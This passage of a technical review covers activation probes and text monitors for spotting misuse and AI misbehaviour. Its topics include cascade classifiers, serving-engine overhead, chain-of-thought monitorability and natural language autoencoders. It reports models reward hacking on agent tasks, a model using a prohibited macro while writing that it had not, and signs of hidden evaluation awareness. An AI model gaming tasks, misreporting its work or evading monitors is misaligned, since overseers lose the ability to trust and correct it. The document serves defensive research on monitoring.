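| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
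| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 5.35% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The rolling-means probe largely solved the problem of long prompts. It missed 3% of long attacks, fewer than Flash did, without having trained on any. An attention probe that did train on long prompts missed 1.3%, so the new design mainly avoided the 22-fold increase in training cost.

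The weighted error in the last row looks much better than most of the rates above it, because the researchers gave most of the weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. Their figures match this formula:

weighted error = (50A + 2B + 5C) / 57

A is the average false positive rate on ordinary prompts, B is the average on harmless security prompts, and C is the average share of attacks missed. For the rolling-means probe these are about 1%, 9% and 17%, which gives 2.6%. The weights reflect the rarity of attacks and the researchers' view that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. But a false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts would wrongly flag 7,000 prompts per million, too many for a probe that refuses requests by itself.

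Changing the weights also changes which detector performs best. The researchers raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the lower weight led to very high miss rates. With the original weights, the rolling-means probe had an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%, but the probe missed 70% of the automated red-teaming attacks. With the final weights, Flash did better than every probe. Kramár and colleagues write in places that their best probes outperform the language models, but the final figures don't support this, and "comparable", the word they use elsewhere, is fairer.

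The differences between the best detectors are also small compared with the uncertainty, so the study can identify a good family of designs but not the best one. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. When they simulated repeating this process, the rolling-means probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time.

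Some of the test sets are also small. The false positive rates on harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the set contained only 61 conversations. If so, the rolling-means probe's 11.5% rate comes from seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

### Two thresholds and a language model

The probe's main advantage is that it needs less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier. For example, a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters does about 8 billion multiplications per token. If its activations have 4,096 numbers, the probe's small MLP needs about 420,000 multiplications per token, roughly 19,000 times fewer.

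In the two-threshold cascade, the probe scores every prompt, and a language model checks only those with scores between the lower threshold, τ₁, and the upper threshold, τ₂.

In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check. DeepMind's upper threshold, τ₂, avoids language-model calls on obvious attacks but lets the probe block a prompt on its own. An operator who finds that too risky can raise τ₂ to send more prompts to the language model.

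To choose the thresholds, the researchers sort labelled prompts by probe score and start with a system that sends all of them to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe from both ends of the list, and the probe classifies the lowest-scoring ones as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. Each move avoids a language-model call but may change the number of mistakes, so the procedure starts with the moves that add the fewest mistakes per call avoided. Changing the lower threshold, τ₁, doesn't affect the prompts above the upper threshold, τ₂, so the researchers can work out the two ends separately and then combine them.

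Leaving a decision to the probe saves a call to Flash and sometimes prevents a false alarm. For example, the probe might give a very low score to a harmless question about an old data breach that Flash would have flagged. The table of error rates suggests that this happens fairly often, since Flash flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the rolling-means probe did. Flash can also correct some of the probe's mistakes, because it was much better at recognising attacks spread over several turns.

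The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than that to Flash made the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of its reasoning.

The cascade's advantage in accuracy is uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers used the test data to choose the best share of inputs to defer, which may slightly overstate the cascade's accuracy. They think this matters little because they varied only one quantity.

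The cost saving is much clearer, although its exact size is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues put the cascade's cost at roughly 2% of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. If all prompts cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about 8% as much, or about 3% using the deferred share given in an appendix. The remaining gap could come from deferring mostly short prompts, which cost less to check. On any of these figures, the cascade cuts the cost by more than 90%.

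These comparisons measure computation, not delay. A user whose prompt goes to the second stage waits while another model processes it, unless the first model starts replying in the meantime. For a prompt the size of several code repositories, the wait could be noticeable.

### What a better design did not fix

Like long prompts, attacks that developed over several turns caused trouble, and the rolling-means probe still missed about a quarter of them. The training data contained only 41 such conversations, so the probe had little chance to learn to recognize them.

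A probe with an exponential moving average, which Anthropic's researchers had proposed for long prompts, missed only 5% of these attacks. It did so largely by flagging more of everything, including 75% of the harmless security conversations and 14% of ordinary long prompts. No design did best on every dataset, and the DeepMind researchers conclude that broad generalization needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

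A separate experiment on public datasets supports this. Kramár and colleagues trained the same probe designs on Gemma-2-9B for tasks such as classifying news articles and moral judgements, then tested them on data that resembled the training data. The ordinary attention probe was among the best, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. Its failure on long attacks therefore came from the change in the input, and an operator whose prompts stay close to the training data may not need a more elaborate design.

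Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers, who adjust their prompts to get past a defence. A cascade can make misuse harder and flag careless attackers with little compute, but an operator can't assume that a determined attacker will trigger it.

### From the experiments to Gemini

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that act while the model is running, and still evaluates their coverage of cybersecurity misuse separately from their robustness to attack. It also covers monitoring after launch, action against users' accounts and the trusted-access programme for defenders. So a prompt classifier is one of several defences, and some of the others can act on information that a single prompt doesn't contain.

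The probe research covers prompts in one domain. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag a reply partway through, and they call probes on outputs an important direction for future work. They also did not test agents, which may start from an innocuous instruction and only later run a harmful command. To catch such cases, a monitor would have to keep running after the prompt ends, and the serving software would have to supply new activations at every step.

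## What it costs to run probes inside a serving engine

Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang are optimised for speed, and vLLM by itself gives operators no way to read or change activations (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). Undercurrent, a library Khatri released in November 2026, adds a way to read them. It comes without trained probes, so the operator supplies a probe and a short configuration file listing the layers and tokens it should read.

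### Matching rows to requests

The GPU running the model has to read all the model's weights from memory to generate one token, and this takes about as long for one user as for fifty. Engines therefore process many requests together. Under continuous batching, the engine assembles a new batch at every step, adding requests as they arrive and removing those that finish. It also splits long prompts into chunks processed over several steps. One step can contain 500 tokens of one user's prompt and a single new token for each of 30 other users.

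Inside the model, all these tokens form a single table with one row per token. The table doesn't record whose token is in which row, and the same row may hold someone else's token at the next step. A probe that reads the wrong row could block one person because of another's request.

Undercurrent works out the mapping again at every step from the scheduler's records. For each request, these give the number of tokens already computed, c, and the number scheduled for this step, n. The request takes the next n rows of the table, which hold its positions c to c + n − 1, counting from 0. If its prompt has P tokens, positions from P onwards are generated text. Here is an invented step with three requests:

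| Request | P | c | n | Rows | Positions | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 14 | Fifth generated token |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1–4 | 3–6 | Last four prompt tokens |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | First generated token |

A probe for the last token of the prompt should read only row 4 in this step. If the records list a request that the library doesn't recognise, the library raises an error.

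Code that reads the right row can still easily get the wrong numbers. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, each layer returns the MLP's correction and the running sum separately, and the next layer adds them. Code that takes only the first gets the correction without the residual stream. A probe trained on the residual stream would then produce meaningless scores, with no error message. Undercurrent adds the two itself. Before release, Khatri checked on tiny models that the activations Undercurrent captured in vLLM matched those from Hugging Face Transformers, a simpler library, to within 0.1%.

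### Waiting for a probe, or running it alongside

By default, an inline probe has no time limit. The operator can set a timeout, such as 250 milliseconds, and choose what happens if the probe is late or crashes. Failing open lets generation continue, which suits a probe that only tracks quality. Failing closed ends the reply, which suits a gate when unchecked text would be worse than a truncated answer. If a gate is overloaded, failing closed cuts off innocent users, while failing open lets everything through, so an attacker would have a reason to try to slow it down.

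A probe that timed out on every token would add 250 milliseconds to each one, so after five failures in a row the library logs a warning and returns to its default mode. Because that mode has no time limit, the switch ends the timeouts but also removes the cap on the delay and the automatic stop.

An asynchronous probe's queue holds 32 activations per request unless the operator changes the limit. If the probe is slower than the model, the queue fills up. Khatri tested the three available policies with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token, and a queue of only four:

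| When the queue is full | Activations scored, out of 1,008 | Median time to the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the oldest in the queue | 479 | 2.67 s |
| Discard the new one | 503 | 2.69 s |
| Make generation wait | 1,008 | 5.96 s |

Generation took 2.96 seconds without a probe, so the first two policies didn't slow it down. But they lost about half the activations, so a probe looking for a short harmful passage might miss it entirely. The third policy lost no activations but doubled the generation time, which makes sense for collecting data but removes the reason to run the probe alongside the model.

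### Why a stop arrives late

With Transformers, Undercurrent handles one request at a time and can stop generation before the next token. Khatri trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and prompted the model with an insult. The probe scored the insult 0.991 during prefill, and generation stopped after one token, a line break.

On vLLM, stopping generation takes longer because the engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. If a probe fires while the model is computing token 40, the engine will have scheduled another step by the time the cancellation takes effect, so the model also generates token 41. Khatri expects at least one extra token, and a few under heavy load. If the engine runs in a separate process from the library, the probe's result can also arrive up to one step later.

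One or two extra tokens rarely matter in ordinary text, since dangerous instructions take many more than that. An operator worried about them can hold back the last few tokens before sending the reply to the user. The lag matters even less for an agent, as long as no command runs until it is complete.

Waiting is a bigger problem because all the rows in a batch pass through each layer together. If the engine pauses at layer 16 for one user's probe, layer 17 can't start for anyone. Suppose 50 requests share a batch, each step takes 10 milliseconds, and one probe uses its full 250-millisecond timeout. Each user loses the time for 25 tokens, or 1,250 tokens across the batch. Undercurrent's documentation therefore advises against timed waits when many users share the engine. An inline probe without a timeout also holds up the whole batch while it runs, so it has to be fast.

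### Adding up the delay

Khatri gives an approximate formula for how much inline probes add to each step:

added delay ≈ Σ_e m_e · (t_c + t_e)

The sum runs over the inline probes e. Here m_e is the number of activations probe e reads in that step, t_c is the time to copy one activation to the CPU's memory, and t_e is the time the probe takes to score it. The sum includes the number of readings but not the size of the model. A probe that reads only the end of the prompt adds a delay once per request, while one that reads every generated token adds a delay at every step.

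Khatri measured the scoring time with GPT-2 on a laptop CPU. A norm probe, which only computes the length of an activation, took about 24 microseconds. A small neural probe with 256 hidden units took about 160 microseconds. Eight of the neural probes added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, or 2.7%. This was too small to detect in overall speed, which varied by about 5% between runs even without probes. Khatri makes no claim about the overhead on GPUs.

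A GPU usually generates tokens faster, so the same delay would take up more of each step. If the eight probes still took 1.28 milliseconds and a step took 10, they would add 12.8% to the step time. Ten milliseconds is realistic for a fast GPU. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured 11.78 milliseconds per step for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 serving a single user. On the slower L4, a step took about 62 milliseconds, so the same probes would add about 2%.

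Large batches could make this much worse. If 32 requests shared the 10-millisecond step and the CPU ran eight probes for each request in turn, the probes would take 41 milliseconds, about four times as long as the step. A GPU could avoid most of this delay by scoring the activations for all 32 requests in one operation. Undercurrent's first version copies every activation to the CPU before scoring it, and Khatri lists running the probes on the GPU as future work.

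### Why operation counts understate the delay

The overhead looks much smaller when measured in arithmetic operations. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000, or 0.00005% as many. An SAE needs far more, although detecting features requires running only its encoder, the half that computes how strongly each feature is active. An encoder with 65,536 features takes 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 operations, about 0.54 billion, or 3.4% of the model's own.

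By this count, a linear probe adds almost no overhead. But *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it saved one layer's activations in a 30-billion-parameter model without scoring them.

Part of the reason is copying. One activation of 4,096 numbers takes up only 16 kilobytes, but the GPU and CPU normally work without waiting for each other, and a badly timed copy forces them to wait. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a way to avoid this in SGLang. The company wanted to record 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Its software quickly copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, and a separate process moves it to the CPU later. The system handled 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. This works well for recording, but an inline gate can't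 wait for the delayed transfer. For a gate, it is better to compute the score on the GPU and copy only the result, which takes up about four bytes.

The other reason is that reading activations can disable one of the engine's main optimisations. Each step of the model runs many short GPU programs, which the CPU would normally launch one by one. The engine can instead record the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and replay it with a single launch. The replay requires fixed sizes and memory addresses, so engines record graphs for several batch sizes and pad smaller batches with dummy tokens. *CoRun* (2026) gives the example of a 31-token batch running on a graph for 32.

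Undercurrent reads activations with Python code attached to the model's layers. This code doesn't run when the engine replays a CUDA graph, so the library has to run vLLM without graphs. That can slow generation even when the probe itself does almost no arithmetic. In Chen's test, running without graphs raised the time per step on the H100 from 11.78 to 14.83 milliseconds, an increase of 26%. On the L4 it added only about 3%, because kernel launches take up a much smaller share of the time on a slower GPU.

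Probes that read only the prompt could avoid most of this overhead. According to *CoRun*, engines commonly run prefill without graphs because prompts vary widely in length. In principle, an engine could attach a probe during prefill and keep its graphs for decoding. This would work for a prompt gate like Google DeepMind's, but not for a probe that monitors the reply.

### Measurements on GPUs

Another solution is to make the probe part of the graph. *OrigaMI*, by Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), describes a version of vLLM that compiles both probes and steering into the graph. A small table in GPU memory lists which probes and steering apply to each request. The engine updates this table before each step, so the graph never has to change. Blum and colleagues tested the system at full load on Nvidia A100 GPUs, with models of 8 to 123 billion parameters. *EasySteer*, by Xu, Mei and colleagues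 (2025), is a vLLM-based tool for steering only.

| What ran | Measured by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One probe or steering method, inside the graph | Blum and colleagues | 1.8% lower throughput on average |
| Six methods at once, inside the graph | Blum and colleagues | 9.7% lower throughput |
| SAE on one layer | Blum and colleagues | 2.6–9.1% more time per token |
| SAEs on five layers | Blum and colleagues | 13.5–42.8% more time per token |
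| Steering every layer with EasySteer | Xu and colleagues | 6.5–12.3% lower throughput |
| Steering one layer with NNsight | Blum and colleagues | 154% more time per token |
| Steering one layer with TransformerLens | Blum and colleagues | 443% more time per token |

NNsight and TransformerLens are research tools that weren't designed for live traffic at this scale. Blum and colleagues attribute their slowness to the loss of CUDA graphs. But losing the graphs slowed Chen's model by only 26%, so the tools' own code probably accounts for much of the rest.

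Blum and colleagues found that EasySteer's general mode, which runs without graphs, increased the time per token by 148% to 510%, far more than the modest losses its developers reported. Different baselines probably explain the gap. Blum and colleagues compared the general mode with vLLM running with graphs. In the developers' test, unsteered vLLM took about 15 milliseconds per token for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which is slow enough to suggest that it was running without graphs. When EasySteer's simpler methods ran inside the graph, they added about as little overhead as OrigaMI's.

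The one-layer SAE results range from close to the 3.4% from the operation count to well above it, partly because SAEs take up memory. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, five SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU. That left less room for the KV cache, which stores the model's earlier computations for every active request, so the engine could run only about 35 requests at once instead of 50. Switching off the SAEs' computation let the engine complete 12% more requests, and freeing their memory added another 20%. So in this test, the SAEs' memory use slowed the engine more than their computation did. Linear probes don't have this problem because their weights take up a few kilobytes.

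Working inside the graph also lets an operator intervene sooner. One of the methods in OrigaMI tests an activation at layer 12 and, if the test is positive, adds a refusal direction at layers 15 to 23 during the same step. This affects the token the model is currently computing, whereas a stop takes effect at least one token later. Steering is therefore the fastest response available, though it may lower the quality of the reply.

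There is less evidence for SGLang. In *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built probes into SGLang's CUDA graphs and found that the overhead of reading a single layer was too small to distinguish from normal variation. These probes look for corrupted data in the model's memory of earlier tokens rather than harmful text, but both tasks require getting numbers out of the engine without slowing it down. The newest version of IBM's vLLM Hook also works inside CUDA graphs, and Ko and colleagues describe its effect on decoding speed as small.

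### The same probe in a different batch

Continuous batching also affects the probes' verdicts. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice, with rounding each time, gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPUs may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations depending on how many other people are using the service.

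In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Khatri tested whether this matters. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 768 probes, which classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe with one batch size and numerical format, then tested it with others. The models always chose the most probable next token, so that any difference in the text came from rounding. The table shows how often a probe reached a different verdict on the same example in two runs:

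| Token that the probe read | Average change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated text matched | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.04 points | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 points | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 points | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 points | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

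Most of the changed verdicts don't show up in accuracy because they cancel out. For example, if a probe classifies 1,000 messages twice, and 15 correct verdicts become wrong while 12 wrong ones become correct, 27 verdicts change but accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The ranking of examples also hardly changed, with AUROC moving by at most 0.05 percentage points. Most of the changed verdicts were for examples close to the threshold.

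Rounding mainly changed the text the probe read, and rarely changed a verdict directly. When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference decides between them. In bfloat16, a new batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of the examples, and by the 20th token the text had changed for a quarter of them.

These results are reassuring for a gate that reads only the prompt, but harder to interpret for one that reads the reply. The study's labels described the prompt, so a changed verdict was always an inconsistency, but a monitor that judges replies may be right to change its verdict when the reply changes. Many services also choose tokens partly at random, so their replies vary between runs even without rounding.

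The tests were also easier than real use, with batches of at most 16 requests and two simple tasks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work at low false positive rates on harder examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of positives caught changed by at most 0.34 percentage points, but production gates often need a false positive rate of 0.1%.

An operator who later wants to check why a gate stopped a reply may not be able to reproduce the decision by resending the prompt, since the model might write something else. Saving the generated tokens and running the model over that exact text is safer. Using 32-bit numbers for the check also helps, since changing the batch size didn't alter any of 201,960 verdicts in that format.

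## What activations add to a monitor that reads the text

A text monitor avoids the considerable work of reading activations inside a serving engine. It needs only the words, so an operator can use the same one on any model, including a model that another company runs. A probe fits only the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe. If the text monitor is a language model, the operator can ask why it flagged an exchange and check the passage it cites, while a probe returns only a number. A language model can also follow a long task. If an agent exports a customer list at step 3 and uploads a file to an unfamiliar server at step 40, either step could be routine, but a monitor that reads the whole record can connect them.

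Many current models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can read this reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave, although they will miss some misbehaviour and this kind of monitoring may not remain possible. Operators of AI agents now typically use one frontier model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A probe is worth installing only if it costs less to run than such a monitor or catches something the monitor misses.

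### Probes for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) directly compares activation probes with monitors that read the text. The task was to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Most of these conversations are innocent, so an operator would want to check them more carefully rather than block them.

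The researchers had GPT-4o write the training data. When they asked for examples directly, certain words revealed whether the stakes were high or low, so they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages about each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. In one low-stakes message, the writer rages about friends who can't decide where to have dinner. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, rated 4 to 7.

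For testing, the researchers used about 6,500 conversations from six other datasets, including medical records, mental-health discussions and exchanges where a model uses tools. Most of this text came from people, so it differed considerably from the training data. GPT-4o labelled these conversations too, and the researchers balanced each dataset so that half its conversations were high-stakes.

The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers tried six ways of combining the tokens: the mean score, the maximum, the last token alone, the highest average in a sliding window, an attention probe, and a "softmax" probe that gives the highest-scoring tokens the most weight. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. The mean probe's success reverses the result for long Gemini prompts, where averaging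 over the whole prompt hid the attack. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, so a probe that picks out one passage loses the context.

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the unfamiliar datasets. The table compares them with the text monitors. Prompted monitors are ordinary language models given instructions, while fine-tuned monitors were trained further on the same synthetic data as the probes.

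| Text monitor | AUROC, against the probes | Share caught at 1% false positives, against the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Models with 1 billion parameters | Lower | Lower |
| Gemma-3-12B, fine-tuned | Lower | Lower |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompted | Lower | Higher |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Lower | Higher |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Higher | Higher |
| Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | Higher | Higher |

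The last column matters more for a gate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. If 10,000 of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 4,300 and the text monitor 5,500, and each would also flag 9,900 ordinary conversations. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

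Training on as few as 32 examples from the target data improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The fine-tuned text monitors didn't get the same extra examples, and might have improved just as much with them.

The probe made some crude mistakes in hand-written tests. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss a request for advice on "responsible money laundering", and its score fell when a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary came before a request for instructions on harassing people. A capable language model is less likely to make these mistakes because it can consider how the words fit together.

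### Where the factor of a million comes from

McKenzie and colleagues say their probes use about a million times less computation than text monitors of similar accuracy. A rough count of operations gives a similar figure. Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, and an attention probe with one head multiplies it by two lists of that length, which takes about 33,000 operations per token. A text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or roughly 490,000 times as many. With 70 billion parameters, the ratio is about 4 million.

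The comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations. That is reasonable if Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user, although extracting activations from the serving engine adds overhead. But an operator who ran the model only to obtain activations would use more compute than most of the text monitors require.

The probe also saves much less compute when it is the first stage of a cascade, which is how McKenzie and colleagues recommend using it. Their cascade ranks conversations by probe score, sends the k% closest to the median to a language model, and averages the two scores for those conversations. When it sent 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it performed as well as that model did when checking all of them. That reduces compute by a factor of about 2.5, and they report two- to threefold savings in general. Anthropic's production probe, by comparison,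 passes on only about 5.5% of traffic.

The median rule also depends on the test data being balanced. With 1,000 conversations and k = 10, the language model checks those ranked 451 to 550. If half the conversations are high-stakes, these are the doubtful cases. But if only ten are high-stakes, most of them will rank near the top, and the language model will check ordinary conversations from the middle instead. An operator with real traffic would do better to choose fixed thresholds, as Google DeepMind's researchers did.

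Besides saving computation, the probe seemed to add some information. Combining it with a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model worked better than using either alone, even though that model performed worse than the probe, so the two probably made different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states are detectable only from inside the model. They couldn't test this because GPT-4o produced all the labels by reading text.

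### When the reasoning goes unwritten

That question matters most for agents, whose actions can look harmless even when the reasons for them do not. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An agent with more access can do more harm by making a mistake or exceeding its instructions. A monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review before the harm occurs, but AISI warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

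One of these techniques is reading the chain of thought. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic and others increasingly worry that more of a model's thinking happens without appearing in writing. As evidence, Lindsey cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's finding is more direct evidence of a decline in monitorability because it compares how well the two models can be monitored. Anthropic's finding is about an ability, and a model that can reason without writing may still write its reasoning down when it matters.

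OpenAI has also studied the causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how much control it has over what it writes in one. Models that predicted text better after initial training were also better at solving problems without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase control over the chain of thought, as could training on text from other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. Initial training aims to improve prediction, so some of the decline in monitorability seems to come from ordinary progress.

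AISI's own tests of frontier models before release support the same conclusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Developers may be able to reverse part of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer:

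mutual information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty after reading the reasoning

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes one of them 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits. The training improved monitoring in three models after other training had made their chains of thought less informative. In models without that loss, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. The result for probes is also a warning, because probes often use activations at the tokens of the written reasoning and may have less to use if the model writes less of it.

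Both companies are nevertheless turning to activations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. OpenAI already uses such monitors on its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as "layer 0" of the company's internal system. Above them are a language model that reviews what the agents do, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response, so here too the probes supplement the text monitor.

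### Detecting agents that cheat

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) offers some evidence that probes can detect what text monitors miss. Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing what the developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading software. Goodfire tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks. By the company's count, the models cheated in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the tasks. The count includes attempts in which a model copied a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently.

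To find a signal of cheating, the researchers averaged activations over sets of simple synthetic coding examples and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that strongly activated this direction. One described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast in use, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in street maps. Neither passage is a coding example, so the direction seems to represent something broader than the style of the synthetic examples.

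Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. It proposes using them during training to pause an attempt in progress or to find tasks that encourage cheating. Catching cases that text monitors miss would be an advantage, but it doesn't show that the probes are better overall, since text monitors may also catch cases that the probes miss. The very high rate of cheating also makes false alarms less of a problem. If a detector catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, about 97% of its flags are correct when 70% of attempts involve cheating, but only about 14% are correct when 1% do.

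### Turning an activation into a description

Goodfire's researchers had to decide in advance to look for cheating. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in readable text without anyone naming a property first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is text.

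An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives an activation x in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor, R, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

error = average of |x − R(V(x))|²

The researchers report the quality of the result as the fraction of variance explained:

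variance explained = 1 − error / average of |x − mean activation|²

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the original activations more accurately. Accuracy is measured as the fraction of variance explained. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones lie at an average squared distance of 3 from the originals, the fraction is 0.7. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

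This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both halves on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. When they skipped this step, some verbalisers ended up producing garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, well before the reply began, the NLA descriptions referred to a user whose first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. A text monitor could have flagged the Russian reply, but the text gave little indication of the cause.

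In another test, researchers rigged Opus 4.6's calculator to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and a separate method based on SAE features supported this. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, produced misleading text. Its instructions prohibited macros, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

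The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were positive in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were positive, and both were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. The measure therefore seems to respond to something real, although nobody can check it against the model's actual beliefs.

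Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affected behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They edited the description of one activation, changing "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation made odd answers much more common. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time, so a plausible description doesn't guarantee that editing it will steer the model reliably.

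### Why NLAs suit investigations better than live gates

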